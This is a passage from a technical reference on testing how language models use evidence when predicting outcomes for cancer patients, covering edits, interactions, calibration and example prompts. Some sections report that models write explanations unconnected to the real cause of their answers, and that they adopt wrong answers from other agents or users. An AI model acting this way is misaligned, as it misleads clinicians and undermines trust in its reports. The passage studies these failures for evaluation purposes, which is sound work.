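| All | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Disease state | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Sites of metastasis | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Age, sex, race, smoking | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Earlier treatment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gene mutations | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
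| Pathology | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

These results could mean that GPT-5.6-Sol relies on a few prominent facts. In MSK-CHORD, it ranked patients as well as the forest when both had only the disease state. Adding the remaining features raised the forest's C-index by 0.06 but GPT-5.6-Sol's by only 0.02. The forest may have learned local patterns that an outside model could not have learned, but the extra detail still helped GPT-5.6-Sol little.

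Zambrano Chaves and colleagues prefer a more favourable reading, in which the model weighs facts much as a fitted statistical model does. In MSK-CHORD, the groups of features that most improved the forest's predictions also most improved GPT-5.6-Sol's, and stage should carry a lot of weight in lung cancer. The Providence results also support this reading. Disease state alone gave a C-index of only 0.62 there, and the full record raised it to 0.71, so the model can use other facts when disease state is less informative. Providence had no data on progression, and the four stages account for only 51% of its lung patients, compared with 99% in MSK-CHORD.

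GPT-5.6-Sol most likely has sensible priorities but makes too little use of the details. The test can't determine whether this is true, because it measures how well the model predicts from part of a record, not how it weighs the parts of a full one. In the invented group of 200 patients, for example, the best yes/no forecaster is right 148 times with the blood tests alone and 148 times with the metastasis count added, so a forecaster who ignores the count would get the same score as one who weighs it correctly.

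### Editing one fact

Changing one fact in a full record and asking again, as MedEinst does, tests how much a prediction relies on that fact. The resulting change in the prediction must then be compared with the correct change. For the 200 invented patients, going from few metastases to many while the blood tests stay the same should multiply the odds of death by about 1.3. The same edit multiplies the odds by 3.8 for a forecaster who looks only at metastases, and also for one who uses both facts but treats them as independent. This edit shows that both overreact, but not why. A second edit, to the blood tests, would distinguish them, because only the second forecaster's prediction would change.

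Some of the change in a prediction after an edit may be noise, so researchers should also repeat the unedited prompt. When Zambrano Chaves and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol three times on MSK-CHORD, a patient's predicted survival time typically varied by about 0.23 years (2.8 months). A two-month shift in a single patient's prediction would therefore be very weak evidence that the edit had an effect.

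The edited record must also make medical sense. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how robust medical language models are to edits, argues that medical text needs stricter rules on plausibility and direction than ordinary text.

A simpler approach is to delete a fact. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tests medical explanations by removing the text a model cites and checking whether its answer changes. The result is easy to interpret, but the probability behind a yes/no answer can change a lot without changing the answer. The answer may also stay the same because the record contains the information elsewhere. For example, deleting the list of metastases from a summary that still includes "stage IV" removes the details but not the fact that the cancer has spread.

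### Scoring each piece of evidence

Probabilities can reveal effects too small to change an answer, and combinations of facts can reveal effects that single edits miss. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (July 2026), Liao, Deng and Ren used both methods to study five small open-weight models. They took 500 simulated patients from DDXPlus and chose eight pieces of evidence for each, such as symptoms, family history and explicit statements that a symptom was absent. They gave the models all 256 combinations of the eight, along with a list of possible diagnoses. They also ran a smaller version on 400 cases from two collections of case reports.

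For each combination, they computed how strongly the model preferred a diagnosis to its closest rival:

margin = log P(diagnosis) − log P(closest rival)

The joint effect of two facts, beyond what each does alone, is then:

interaction(a, b) = margin(a and b) − margin(a) − margin(b) + margin(neither)

Suppose a model's margin for "PSA will respond" is 0 with no facts, −1 with many metastases, +2 with high uptake and +0.2 with both. Many metastases lower the margin by 1 on their own and by 1.8 when the model is also given the high uptake, so a single number can't describe their effect. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 0.2 + 1 − 2 + 0 = −0.8.

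One of the audit's edits removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness, from the record of a patient with the disease. The edit lowered Qwen2.5-7B's margin by 9.50, although myasthenia remained its first choice. If the margin uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's preference for myasthenia over the closest rival fell by a factor of about 13,000. BioMistral-7B's margin fell by 6.13, and its diagnosis changed.

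Family history is relevant to this diagnosis, so the models were right to use it. Liao and colleagues conclude that naming the disease inflated the models' confidence, but they don't claim it was the only reason for their answers. Bone metastases could have a similar effect on a survival forecast. But the size of an effect doesn't show whether it is excessive. In a case of lupus, an autoimmune disease that often causes rashes, removing the skin findings lowered the margin by 7.50, and the model had good reason to rely on them.

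Five doctors reviewed 130 of the strongest interactions in the audit and judged 111 valid, eight questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid interactions involved absent findings. In one, "no recent travel" increased a model's support for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Testing one fact at a time found none of the 11, and testing pairs found four. Testing combinations of up to three facts found all 11, but this was guaranteed because the doctors' sample came from those results.

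The number of combinations limits this method. A patient summary with 30 facts has more than a billion, and even testing only up to three facts at a time would require 4,526 prompts per patient. The results also depend on how a fact is removed. When Liao and colleagues wrote "not specified" instead of deleting the evidence, the number of suspicious interactions per case fell for every model, and for BioMistral it fell from 1.38 to 0.15.

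### Reading the stated reasons

A model's own explanation is the easiest evidence to collect, because the model can be prompted to write one. *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes* (Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 wrote about real cancer patients. A version of the study appeared in npj Digital Medicine in 2026, according to a newsletter by the physician Bhargav Patel.

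The team developed its error categories on 600 answers about 40 patients with breast or pancreatic cancer. It then applied them to 822 answers about 24 prostate cancer patients at Mayo Clinic, whose disease ranged from localised to metastatic castration-resistant. The researchers asked GPT-4 to extract facts, analyse them or recommend care. They hid the section of each note with the doctor's assessment and plan.

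The error categories have three levels. The broadest separates comprehension errors from reasoning errors, the next describes what went wrong, such as a false association or a missing step, and the last connects the error to a known human bias. Confirmation bias, which means favouring facts that fit a first impression and dismissing those that don't, accounted for 31.6% of errors in extraction and analysis. Anchoring bias, or giving too much weight to initial findings, was the most common bias in recommendations. Of these categories, it is the closest to overweighting a surface cue.

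The paper's abstract reports reasoning errors in 23% of answers, but its discussion gives 19.7%. The two figures are consistent if 23% of answers contained an error of any kind, because the discussion attributes 85.4% of mistakes to reasoning, and 85.4% of 23% is about 19.6%.

For 487 recommendations, reviewers also rated the likely effect on the patient from 1 (potentially harmful) to 5 (optimal) and compared the advice with US cancer guidelines. Recommendations with reasoning errors were rated much lower and departed from the guidelines more often. The risk seemed greatest for questions about managing mCRPC. This doesn't prove that flawed reasoning caused the bad advice, because hard cases could produce both, and a reviewer who sees a bad recommendation may look harder for a flaw in its reasoning. Kenaston and colleagues tested only GPT-4-32k, which is now old, and didn't compare it with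 doctors on the same notes.

Other models were poor substitutes for the human reviewers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human label for only 26% of the flawed answers about breast and pancreatic cancer, and 44% when the researchers asked about each type of error separately.

Even a perfect review of a model's explanation would assess only the written argument, not the process that produced the answer. In *ClinicRealm*, a comparison of language models with conventional prediction methods, five clinicians rated a model's explanations for its predictions of death in hospital. The average ratings were between 4.3 and 4.65 out of 5 for predictions from discharge summaries. These ratings show that the explanations were plausible, but a model could generate a plausible explanation for an answer it had reached in some other way.

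### Why the stated reason may not be the cause

GPT-4o wrote about G1_06 that "Bone metastases indicate advanced disease". This is true, but about nine in ten patients in the Lu-PSMA trials had bone metastases, so the sentence could accompany almost any pessimistic prediction. GPT-4o might have predicted a bad outcome because chemotherapy had failed, or because it tends to predict bad outcomes in general, and then mentioned the metastases because doing so is standard.

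A model writes text in order, so an explanation that follows the answer can't have caused it. An explanation written first can influence the answer, but the model still has access to the whole patient summary and may use that instead.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, demonstrated the second possibility in very small models. They trained the models on arithmetic problems with one written intermediate step, using numbers that wrap around at 97, like hours on a clock. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19, which is −1 and wraps around to 96. The researchers then replaced the 18 with another number, such as 50. A model that uses its written step should answer 50 − 19 = 31, while one that works directly from the original problem should still answer 96.

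When few of the intermediate steps in the training data were wrong, the models used the step they wrote. Above a critical error rate, they increasingly ignored that step and worked from the original problem, though they still wrote it down. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a model whose written reasoning has little effect on its answer. These models are far simpler than GPT-4o, so the results can't be used to estimate how often medical explanations are unfaithful.

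Larger models can also give explanations that omit what actually influenced their answers. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which irrelevant features of a prompt steered the answers but never appeared in the explanations. The review concludes that no checklist for correct and complete reasoning can detect this problem, and that researchers have to intervene and see what changes.

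For G1_06, a researcher could replace the bone metastases with cancer confined to the lymph nodes, keep the bright PSMA scan and the failed chemotherapy, and ask GPT-4o for a new prediction. If it still predicted failure, the bone metastases were not necessary for its answer, regardless of what it wrote about them.

### Wrong answers from other agents

In a group of agents, one agent's answer can also sway another's prediction. *Agents Catching Agents* (Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues, 2026) compared this influence with that of test-format cues, such as the order of the answer options or the length of the correct one, in two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the cheaper Flash-Lite.

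The format cues had little effect. On 100 questions from the US medical licensing exam, they changed 5% to 6% of Flash's answers, which was no more than the variation from asking the same question twice. They changed 9% to 16% of Flash-Lite's answers.

Other agents had much more influence, at least when two of them agreed. The tested model adopted a single agent's wrong answer in none of 20 cases. When two agents gave the same wrong answer without arguments, the model adopted it in 15 of 40 cases, and in 12 of those 15 it had answered correctly on its own. In another comparison, the model adopted 42% of wrong answers worded confidently and 14% of those worded hesitantly.

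The effect was even stronger in a test that resembles outcome prediction. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues gave a model the records of seriously ill patients, half of whom had died in hospital. Changing the units or order of the facts had no clear effect. But when two agents presented as senior colleagues gave the wrong answer, the model agreed with them in all 115 cases, although it had been right in 71% of them on its own.

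Instructions can reduce this. On 120 hard exam questions, the model adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time with no particular instructions and 12% of the time when it was asked for a critical review.

The researchers scripted the wrong answers, so these figures measure how easily an error spreads, not how often two agents would make the same error independently. Agents are likely to share errors when they all run on the same model and read the same alarming details. The MedAgents discussion of G1_06 looks like an example, but GPT-4o made the same wrong predictions without any discussion, so social influence isn't needed to explain the result.

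Recording each agent's answer before and after the discussion would show whether the discussion changed it. Such influence is less likely in TheraAgent because its first three agents extract facts separately and don't see each other's predictions. An extraction error can still affect every later step.

### Averaging over edited versions

If a cue changes a prediction too much, one remedy is to make the prediction with several values of the cue and average the results. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, developed this method for users who can't retrain a model. A second model or a simple program rewrites the text once for each possible value of the cue, and the original model makes a prediction for every version:

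final prediction = w₁ × prediction(version 1) + w₂ × prediction(version 2) + …

The weights add up to 1. With fixed weights, the final prediction no longer depends on which value the original text contained. Differences between the predictions also show how strongly the model responds to the cue.

In one experiment, models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct after reading the user's opinion, which was usually wrong in the test set. Six open-weight models had an average AUROC of 0.113, far worse than chance, because they tended to agree with the user. Averaging their predictions over three versions of the opinion, with equal weights, raised this to 0.609. In a second experiment, where models had to tell lawyers from paralegals and the cue was gender, the gain was much smaller (from 0.762 to 0.792).

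Matton and colleagues prove that fixed weights give the best possible ranking among methods that don't depend on the cue, though the probabilities may be wrong. The proof assumes that the researcher knows the cue in advance and that, among cases with the same outcome, the cue is unrelated to the relevant facts. A user's opinion can meet the second condition, but the number of metastases does not, because it is related to blood tests and can itself be prognostic.

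The table gives the predicted risk of death within a year for the 200 invented patients, before and after averaging over "many" and "few" metastases with equal weights.

| Patient | True risk | Ignores blood tests | After averaging | Treats the facts as independent | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many metastases, poor blood tests | 70% | 61% | 45% | 81% | 67% |
| Many metastases, good blood tests | 25% | 61% | 45% | 34% | 23% |
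| Few metastases, poor blood tests | 65% | 29% | 45% | 53% | 67% |
| Few metastases, good blood tests | 20% | 29% | 45% | 12% | 23% |

For the forecaster who treats the two facts as independent, averaging brings all four predictions within three percentage points of the true risk. For the forecaster who ignores the blood tests, it removes the only information they were using, so every patient gets the same prediction of 45%. Averaging can reduce the influence of a cue, but it can't make a model use a fact that it has ignored.

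Even in the successful case, averaging removes the true five-point difference between many and few metastases. The loss would be greater in a group where metastases matter more. Averaging is therefore better suited to differences in a record's wording than to differences in its medical content. For example, a researcher could average the predictions for "widespread bone metastases" and "bone metastases at 12 sites" if both describe the same scan.

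### Overweighting, ignorance and missed information

A wrong answer that mentions only metastases could have at least three explanations. GPT-4o may have found the high PSMA uptake in G1_06's record and counted it as a good sign, but still given the metastases too much weight. It may not have learned that high uptake is a good sign for a patient about to receive Lu-PSMA therapy. Or it may have missed the uptake value in a long scan report.

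Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results when the researcher asks about the fact directly and varies the prompt.

| Explanation | Finds the uptake value when asked | Knows what it means when asked | What should correct the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overweighted cue | Yes | Yes | Removing or playing down the metastases |
| Missing knowledge | Yes | No | Adding the trial result for high uptake |
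| Missed information | Not reliably | Yes | Replacing the long report with a short list of facts |

The researcher should ask the direct questions in separate conversations from the predictions, because they would point the model to the decisive fact. Even correct answers aren't conclusive, since a model might report the uptake value when asked for it but not use it when making a prediction. Changes to the prompt are therefore stronger evidence.

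Those changes also need controls. Adding the sentence "High PSMA uptake is associated with a better PSA response" supplies information but also makes uptake more prominent. A control prompt could repeat the patient's uptake value without explaining it. If both additions correct the prediction equally often, the improvement probably comes from mentioning uptake again rather than from the information about the trial.

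Existing studies suggest that missing knowledge is rarely the main problem in general medicine. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* classified 928 wrong diagnoses of patients with digestive symptoms. Missing knowledge explained only 4.2% of GPT-4o's errors, while ignored key clues explained 72.9% and misinterpreted clues 18.8%. Lu-PSMA therapy is newer and narrower, so gaps in knowledge may be more common there. The category of ignored clues also doesn't distinguish clues the model failed to detect from clues it detected but gave less weight than other evidence, since either could be absent from the written answer.

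Models can also extract a fact correctly but misinterpret it. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, doctors reviewed advice from two models run on a hospital's own computers. In one case, a model mistook a biopsy taken during an examination for an operation that had left some of the tumour behind. Asking the model whether the record mentioned the procedure would not have revealed this error.

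For lung cancer, Survprompt gave the model a short paragraph of clean facts, so long or messy reports cannot explain the results. If the model made too little use of the details, the cause must be how it weighted them or what it had learned about them. In TheraAgent, by contrast, removing the extraction agents reduced performance more than removing the trial evidence did, which is weak evidence that models miss information in real records.

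GPT-4o's errors on the misleading synthetic cases are less likely to come from missed information, because those records should have been easier to read. The trial passages corrected some of these errors, but they could have done so by supplying knowledge, drawing attention to the right facts or making GPT-4o predict good outcomes more often. Editing the metastases in the cases it still got wrong would show how many of those errors depended on the cue.

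## Misjudged patients or a pessimistic threshold

GPT-4o may have scored low on Chen and colleagues' misleading cases without relying on a surface cue. It could be making a threshold error. A model whose threshold for predicting a poor outcome is too low will be wrong about many patients who look ill but do well, even if it ranks every patient correctly by risk. A model that overweights metastases makes a ranking error instead, giving a man with many metastases and good prospects a higher risk than a man with few metastases and poor prospects.

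The table shows scores for death from two invented models.

| Patient | Record looks | Outcome | Pessimistic model | Cue-following model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | died | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | bad | died | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 3 | bad | survived | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 4 | bad | survived | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 5 | good | died | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 6 | good | survived | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 7 | good | survived | 0.20 | 0.20 |
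| 8 | good | survived | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.5, both models wrongly predict death for patients 3 and 4, who look ill but survive. Raising the threshold to 0.75 makes the pessimistic model right about all eight patients, without any new evidence about them. The cue-following model is right about five patients at both thresholds, and no threshold gets it above six. The AUROC is 1 for the pessimistic model and 0.80 for the cue-following model.

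At a threshold of 0.5, the two models give different answers only for Patient 5, who looks well but dies. This is another reason to include both patients who look well but die and patients who look ill but survive.

### Good ranking with inflated risks

Language models can rank patients well and still greatly overstate their risk. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested a 9-billion-parameter model on predictions of death in hospital, made 24 hours after admission. Its AUROC was 0.926, about as good as a conventional method trained on local patients, but its average predicted risk was 31%, when only 2.6% of the patients died. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, predicted about the right risk on average but had an AUROC of only 0.711.

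Lee and colleagues corrected the inflated risks with Platt scaling, which adjusts the log-odds of each prediction. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), and the correction is:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The researchers fitted a and b to local patients with known outcomes. Fifty patients were enough to cut the average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency from 29 percentage points to about three, while the AUROC stayed the same. At this death rate, 50 patients would typically include only one or two deaths, so the correction probably consisted mostly of lowering the predicted risks to reflect how rare deaths are.

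The ranking result may be somewhat inflated, since Lee and colleagues had adapted their model on notes from the same hospital database. But the unadapted model also ranked patients well (0.899) and overestimated their risk even more.

This kind of error also occurs outside hospitals, and it can go in either direction. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested two small models on 31 datasets and found that their probabilities were often too high or too low across the whole range. Models can also rank patients poorly, as the survival estimates of Zambrano Chaves and colleagues showed.

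### Showing the model similar patients

In *Leveraging Dynamic Prompting for Outcome Prediction of Cancer Patients*, Anil, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict outcomes for 503 people with breast cancer and 475 with glioma, a type of brain tumour. For each new patient, a program picked the most similar patients with known outcomes and put their notes and outcomes in the prompt, much as doctors often judge a new patient by recalling similar ones. The team reported a 12% gain in accuracy for glioma and gains of less than 3% for breast cancer.

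This method differs from a plain prompt in three ways: the wording of the question, the presence of examples, and the similarity of those examples to the patient. In November 2026, Zhan and colleagues published a replication that separates their effects. They used 14,164 records of adults with 11 types of cancer from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from one Boston hospital. All the patients had left hospital alive, and in 2,282 cases (16.1%) the patient died within 90 days. The researchers kept 5,666 records, including 912 deaths, for the final test.

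The model was Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. It predicted death within 90 days under five conditions:

1. The patient's discharge summary alone, with the wording of Anil and colleagues' plain prompt.
2. The summary alone, with wording that matched the prompts containing examples.
3. The summary preceded by those of five random patients with the same cancer, with their outcomes.
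4. The summary preceded by those of the five most similar patients, with their outcomes.
5. The same five similar patients, with their outcomes shuffled among them.

A program found similar patients by turning each summary into a list of numbers and looking for the closest lists. The table gives averages over the 11 cancers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivors that the model identified, so a rule that gives everyone the same answer scores 50%.

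| Condition | AUROC | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Predicted to die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary alone, original wording | 0.828 | 46.9% | 66% | 69% |
| Summary alone, matched wording | 0.858 | 75.1% | 75% | 36% |
| With random patients | 0.809 | 82.7% | 69% | 18% |
| With similar patients | 0.818 | 82.8% | 69% | 18% |
| With similar patients, outcomes shuffled | 0.825 | 83.2% | 70% | 18% |
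| Summary alone, matched wording, fitted threshold | 0.858 | 86.5% | 65% | 9% |
| Always predict survival | 0.500 | 83.6% | 50% | 0% |

With the original wording, the model predicted death for 69% of patients, more than four times the true rate. Changing the wording alone nearly halved that figure. Under the original prompt, the model had to rate the patient's "90 day survival outlook" as POSITIVE or NEGATIVE, with neither word defined. The matched prompt defined NEGATIVE as unlikely to survive beyond 90 days. Without that definition, NEGATIVE could reasonably describe the outlook of most people with pancreatic cancer. In an earlier set of records used for development, the original wording produced a NEGATIVE answer for 98% of patients with pancreatic cancer, although 27% died. Some of the model's apparent pessimism may therefore reflect a reasonable reading of a vague prompt.

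Examples of similar patients raised accuracy from 75.1% to 82.8%, which reproduces the benefit that Anil and colleagues reported. But random patients raised it to 82.7%, so similarity contributed almost nothing to the gain. Both kinds of example also made the ranking worse. Compared with the summary alone in matched wording, similar patients lowered the AUROC by 0.034 and random ones by 0.043. (These differences are weighted toward cancers with more precise results, so they don't exactly match the averages in the table.) Similar patients produced a slightly better ranking than random ones, but the 0.006 difference could easily be due to chance, and its 95% confidence interval lay within the 0.03 margin the researchers had set for calling two methods equivalent.

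The examples raised accuracy because they made the model predict death less often. To check this, Zhan and colleagues used the development records to find the most accurate threshold for each cancer and applied it to the test patients. With the summary alone, this gave 86.5% accuracy and beat both kinds of example in all 11 cancers. The threshold added no information about any test patient, but setting it required local patients with known outcomes. A version without them, which predicted death for anyone who scored above the average for their cancer, was only 74.7% accurate.

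### The most accurate threshold is a poor medical rule

When only 16% of patients die, a model can achieve high accuracy by rarely predicting death. The fitted thresholds were all 0.998 or higher, and with them the model predicted death for only 9% of patients. The published averages imply that it identified roughly a third of the patients who died, compared with about three quarters at a threshold of 0.5. A hospital that used the most accurate threshold to arrange early follow-up would miss most of the patients who needed it.

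A better threshold reflects how much harm each kind of mistake does. The 10% that Van Calster and colleagues give for ovarian surgery follows from a formula for calibrated risks:

threshold = harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a missed case)

If failing to prepare one dying patient is four times as bad as arranging one unnecessary early visit, the threshold should be 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Maximising accuracy means using a threshold of 50%. Balanced accuracy isn't a medical goal either, because maximising it gives equal weight to the share of deaths identified and the share of survivors identified. It is useful here only for detecting models that score well by favouring the more common answer.

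The hospital can't apply the formula to Qwen3-8B's raw scores. If a score of 0.99 is too low to predict death accurately, it doesn't mean a 99% risk. The hospital would first have to recalibrate the scores on its own patients, as Lee and colleagues did.

### Answers that follow the outcomes on display

The five similar patients were informative. A simple vote without a language model had an AUROC of 0.72, using the share of the five who died as the risk score. But the model reached 0.86 using the patient's own summary, so adding the examples could easily replace good information with weaker information.

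Zhan and colleagues measured this replacement with a regression on log-odds:

answer with examples = b₀ + b₁ × answer from the summary alone + b₂ × deaths among the five examples

They standardised all three quantities, so each coefficient gives the effect of a typical amount of variation. If the examples had not changed the model's assessment of the patient, b₁ would be 1 and b₂ would be 0. With similar patients, b₁ was 0.55 and b₂ was 0.43. The number of deaths among the examples therefore had almost as much effect as everything the model had inferred from the patient's own summary.

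Part of the 0.43 may be legitimate, because patients at high risk tend to resemble others who died. Randomly drawn patients provide a cleaner test, since the number of deaths among them is unrelated to the new patient's risk. With random patients, b₂ was smaller, at 0.17, but still clearly above zero, so a patient's predicted risk rose when the draw included more people who had died.

Shuffling the outcomes among similar patients hardly changed the coefficients, which suggests that the model responded more to the number of deaths than to which patients had died. This test was weak, because in 48% of cases all five similar patients had the same outcome, so shuffling changed nothing. A second control, on the development records, also suggests this. The researchers chose random patients with the same number of deaths as the similar ones, and the model ranked patients better with the random examples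 in all 11 cancers.

Examples of similar patients seem to have harmed the model's answers more than its internal representation of the record. In the development records, the model's answers had an AUROC of 0.795 with these examples. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state at the same point reached 0.845, almost the same as the model's own answers without examples (0.846). The comparison is imperfect because that internal state also contained the similar patients' outcomes.

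The same worry applies to TheraAgent's memory, which adds the outcomes of similar patients to the final prompt. A statement that four of five similar patients responded could move GPT-4o towards "yes" even if those patients don't resemble the new one in any important way.

### How far the replication reaches

The main result held up in several variations, and examples did not improve the ranking in any of them. A better search program for similar patients recovered about half of the lost AUROC. Replacing full discharge summaries with short ones written by the model reduced the loss to 0.007. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reached an AUROC of 0.871 from the summary alone and lost 0.022 with similar patients as examples and 0.013 with random ones. Excluding patients discharged to a hospice, whose prognosis is usually obvious, made little difference.

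The cause of the loss is less certain. Five examples lengthened the average prompt from about 2,700 tokens to about 16,000, and language models use long texts less reliably. Zhan and colleagues did not test a prompt of the same length without outcomes. The smaller loss with short summaries fits either explanation.

The researchers used records from one hospital and tested only one family of models on one outcome. They had seen the development results before they fixed their analysis plan, but compared the model's scores with the test outcomes only afterwards. More important for the question of surface cues, they did not examine misleading cases separately, and a good overall AUROC could hide ranking errors in those cases.

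Anil and colleagues also found one clear improvement in ranking. Five summarised examples raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model's AUROC for glioma from 0.742 to 0.813. Its AUROC for breast cancer fell from 0.765 to 0.741, which could be chance, as could the smaller Llama-3 model's gains on both cancers. The study didn't compare similar patients with random ones, so it can't show whether similarity produced the improvement in glioma.

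Zhan and colleagues suggest several reasons why similar patients might have helped with the glioma predictions. The model had to predict whether a patient would live more than 14 months, which is close to the group's median survival. A model may identify favourable features but misplace the 14-month cutoff among these patients, and examples can help it place the cutoff correctly. About 39% of the glioma patients lived that long, so five examples would usually include both outcomes. The notes were also less informative relative to the examples. The smaller model predicted the outcome correctly for 65.7% of glioma patients from full notes alone, and predicting the majority outcome among similar patients was correct for about 65%.

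The Lu-PSMA patients resemble the glioma group more than the Boston group in these respects. About half had a PSA response, 12 months is fairly close to the median survival in VISION, and TheraAgent stores short structured profiles. The replication is therefore a good reason to test TheraAgent's memory against random patients, but it doesn't justify assuming that the memory doesn't work.

### How often each method predicted a good outcome

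Chen and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but not how often each method predicted a good outcome. The missing numbers follow from the published ones, and the calculation below is this reference's own. Among the 35 real patients, 18 had a PSA response. GPT-4o's accuracy of 48.6% means 17 right answers and 18 wrong ones. F1 can be written as:

F1 = 2 × correct "yes" answers / (2 × correct "yes" answers + all wrong answers)

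With 18 errors in total, GPT-4o's F1 of 30.8% means that it gave four correct "yes" answers, because 8 / (8 + 18) is 30.8%. It therefore missed 14 of the 18 responders. The other four errors were patients it wrongly predicted would respond, so it predicted a response for eight patients in total. The same steps give the other rows.

| Method | Predicted PSA response (18 had one) | Responders identified | Non-responders identified (of 17) | Predicted survival (22 survived) | Survivors identified | Deaths identified (of 13) |
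|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 4 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| With chain-of-thought | 29 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| With self-consistency | 15 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| With RAG | 18 | 12 | 11 | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| MedAgents | 30 | 15 | 2 | 28 | 18 | 3 |
| TheraAgent (nearest fits) | 24 or 26 | 17 or 18 | 10 or 9 | 29 or 31 | 21 or 22 | 5 or 4 |

TheraAgent's scores don't match any set of whole numbers exactly, so the table gives the two nearest fits for each question. The closest fits differ from the published F1 by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, which could be a reporting error. MDAgents' survival score and MedAgent-Pro's PSA score don't fit exactly either.

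GPT-4o was very pessimistic. In 29 of its 36 errors on the two questions, it predicted a bad outcome for a patient who did well. If a pessimistic model ranks patients well, its few "yes" answers should go to the patients with the best prospects, and most should be right. But GPT-4o predicted a PSA response for eight patients and only four had one, about the same share as in the whole group. Its balanced accuracy was 49% for PSA response and 54% for survival. The eight "yes" answers on PSA response suggest poor ranking as well as a bad threshold, although they are far too few to be sure.

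For PSA response, chain-of-thought prompting changed little besides the threshold. The number of predicted responses rose from eight to 29, with 12 more responders correctly identified and nine more non-responders wrongly predicted to respond. The same prompting left GPT-4o's survival predictions as pessimistic as before. The pessimism must therefore depend on the question and the prompt, since a general pessimism about cancer can't explain both results.

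Adding trial passages to GPT-4o through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) largely removed the pessimism. With RAG, it predicted a PSA response for 18 patients and survival for 18. Pessimistic errors fell from 29 to 14, while optimistic ones rose from seven to ten. Balanced accuracy also rose to about 66% on both questions, so the threshold was probably not the only thing that changed.

The PSA results allow a rough check of whether RAG only lowered the threshold for "yes". If it had, GPT-4o would have kept its eight original "yes" answers and added ten, eight of them for responders. Of the 27 patients left after the first eight, 14 responded. Ten patients picked at random from these 27 would include about five responders on average, and eight or more about 3% of the time. Either GPT-4o had ranked these 27 patients much better than it had chosen its first eight, or the retrieved passages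 improved the ranking.

TheraAgent predicted PSA response better than RAG, with a balanced accuracy of about 77% compared with 66%. It identified five or six more responders than RAG and one or two fewer non-responders. For survival, its balanced accuracy was between 65% and 67%, about the same as RAG's. It predicted that 29 or 31 of the 35 patients would live past 12 months, but only 22 did. It identified nearly every survivor but only four or five of the 13 patients who died, while RAG identified nine.

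TheraAgent's three additional correct survival predictions therefore come from predicting survival more often in a group where most patients survived. RAG would have been more useful to a doctor who wants to know which patients may die within the year. It flagged more of the patients who died, though it also gave more false alarms (eight, compared with at most one for TheraAgent).

### Pessimism doesn't explain MedAgents

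MedAgents predicted a PSA response for 30 of the 35 patients and survival for 28, so its predictions were too optimistic on both questions. But it predicted bad outcomes on both for G1_06, the man with bright bone metastases. Chen and colleagues report MedAgents' scores only for the real patients, so he was probably one of the 35. If so, he was one of only five for whom MedAgents predicted no PSA response.

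MedAgents' threshold was not pessimistic, so it can't explain that error. Either something in his record lowered the prediction, or the answer was a random mistake. The agents' reasons fit the shortcut explanation but don't prove it.

Pessimism could explain more of the results on the 80 misleading synthetic cases. The third column shows how many of these cases each method would get right if it assigned its predictions at random, predicting good outcomes as often as it did for the real patients. This assumes that 70% of the synthetic patients had good outcomes, a figure chosen to match GPT-4o's score.

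| Method | Good outcomes predicted for real patients | Expected accuracy on misleading cases | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 40% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o with RAG | 51% | 51% | 55.0% |
| MedAgent-Pro | 57–60% | 53–54% | 47.5% |
| MDAgents | 60–63% | 54–55% | 51.3% |
| TheraAgent | 76–81% | 60–63% | 78.8% |

RAG's 15-point gain over GPT-4o is only four points more than this crude model predicts, so most of it could come from predicting good outcomes more often. TheraAgent did much better than the model predicts. Its score falls within the 76% to 81% expected if every misleading case had a good outcome, but GPT-4o should then have scored 26% instead of 40%.

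MedAgent-Pro and MDAgents don't fit well under either assumption, since both predicted good outcomes more often than RAG for real patients but did worse on the misleading cases. The methods may also have behaved differently with synthetic records. GPT-4o predicted 79.5% of the clear cases correctly, so it must have been using the record there. The calculation shows only that a shortcut isn't needed to explain the published accuracies, particularly the difference between GPT-4o and RAG.

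### When a common cue acts like a threshold

Both explanations can also apply to the same mistake. If a model sharply lowers its estimate whenever it reads "bone metastases", it does so for about nine in ten of the men in the Lu-PSMA trials. Their ranking relative to each other stays the same, so the result looks like a pessimistic threshold. Lowering the threshold for "yes" would correct most of the errors, even though a surface cue caused them.

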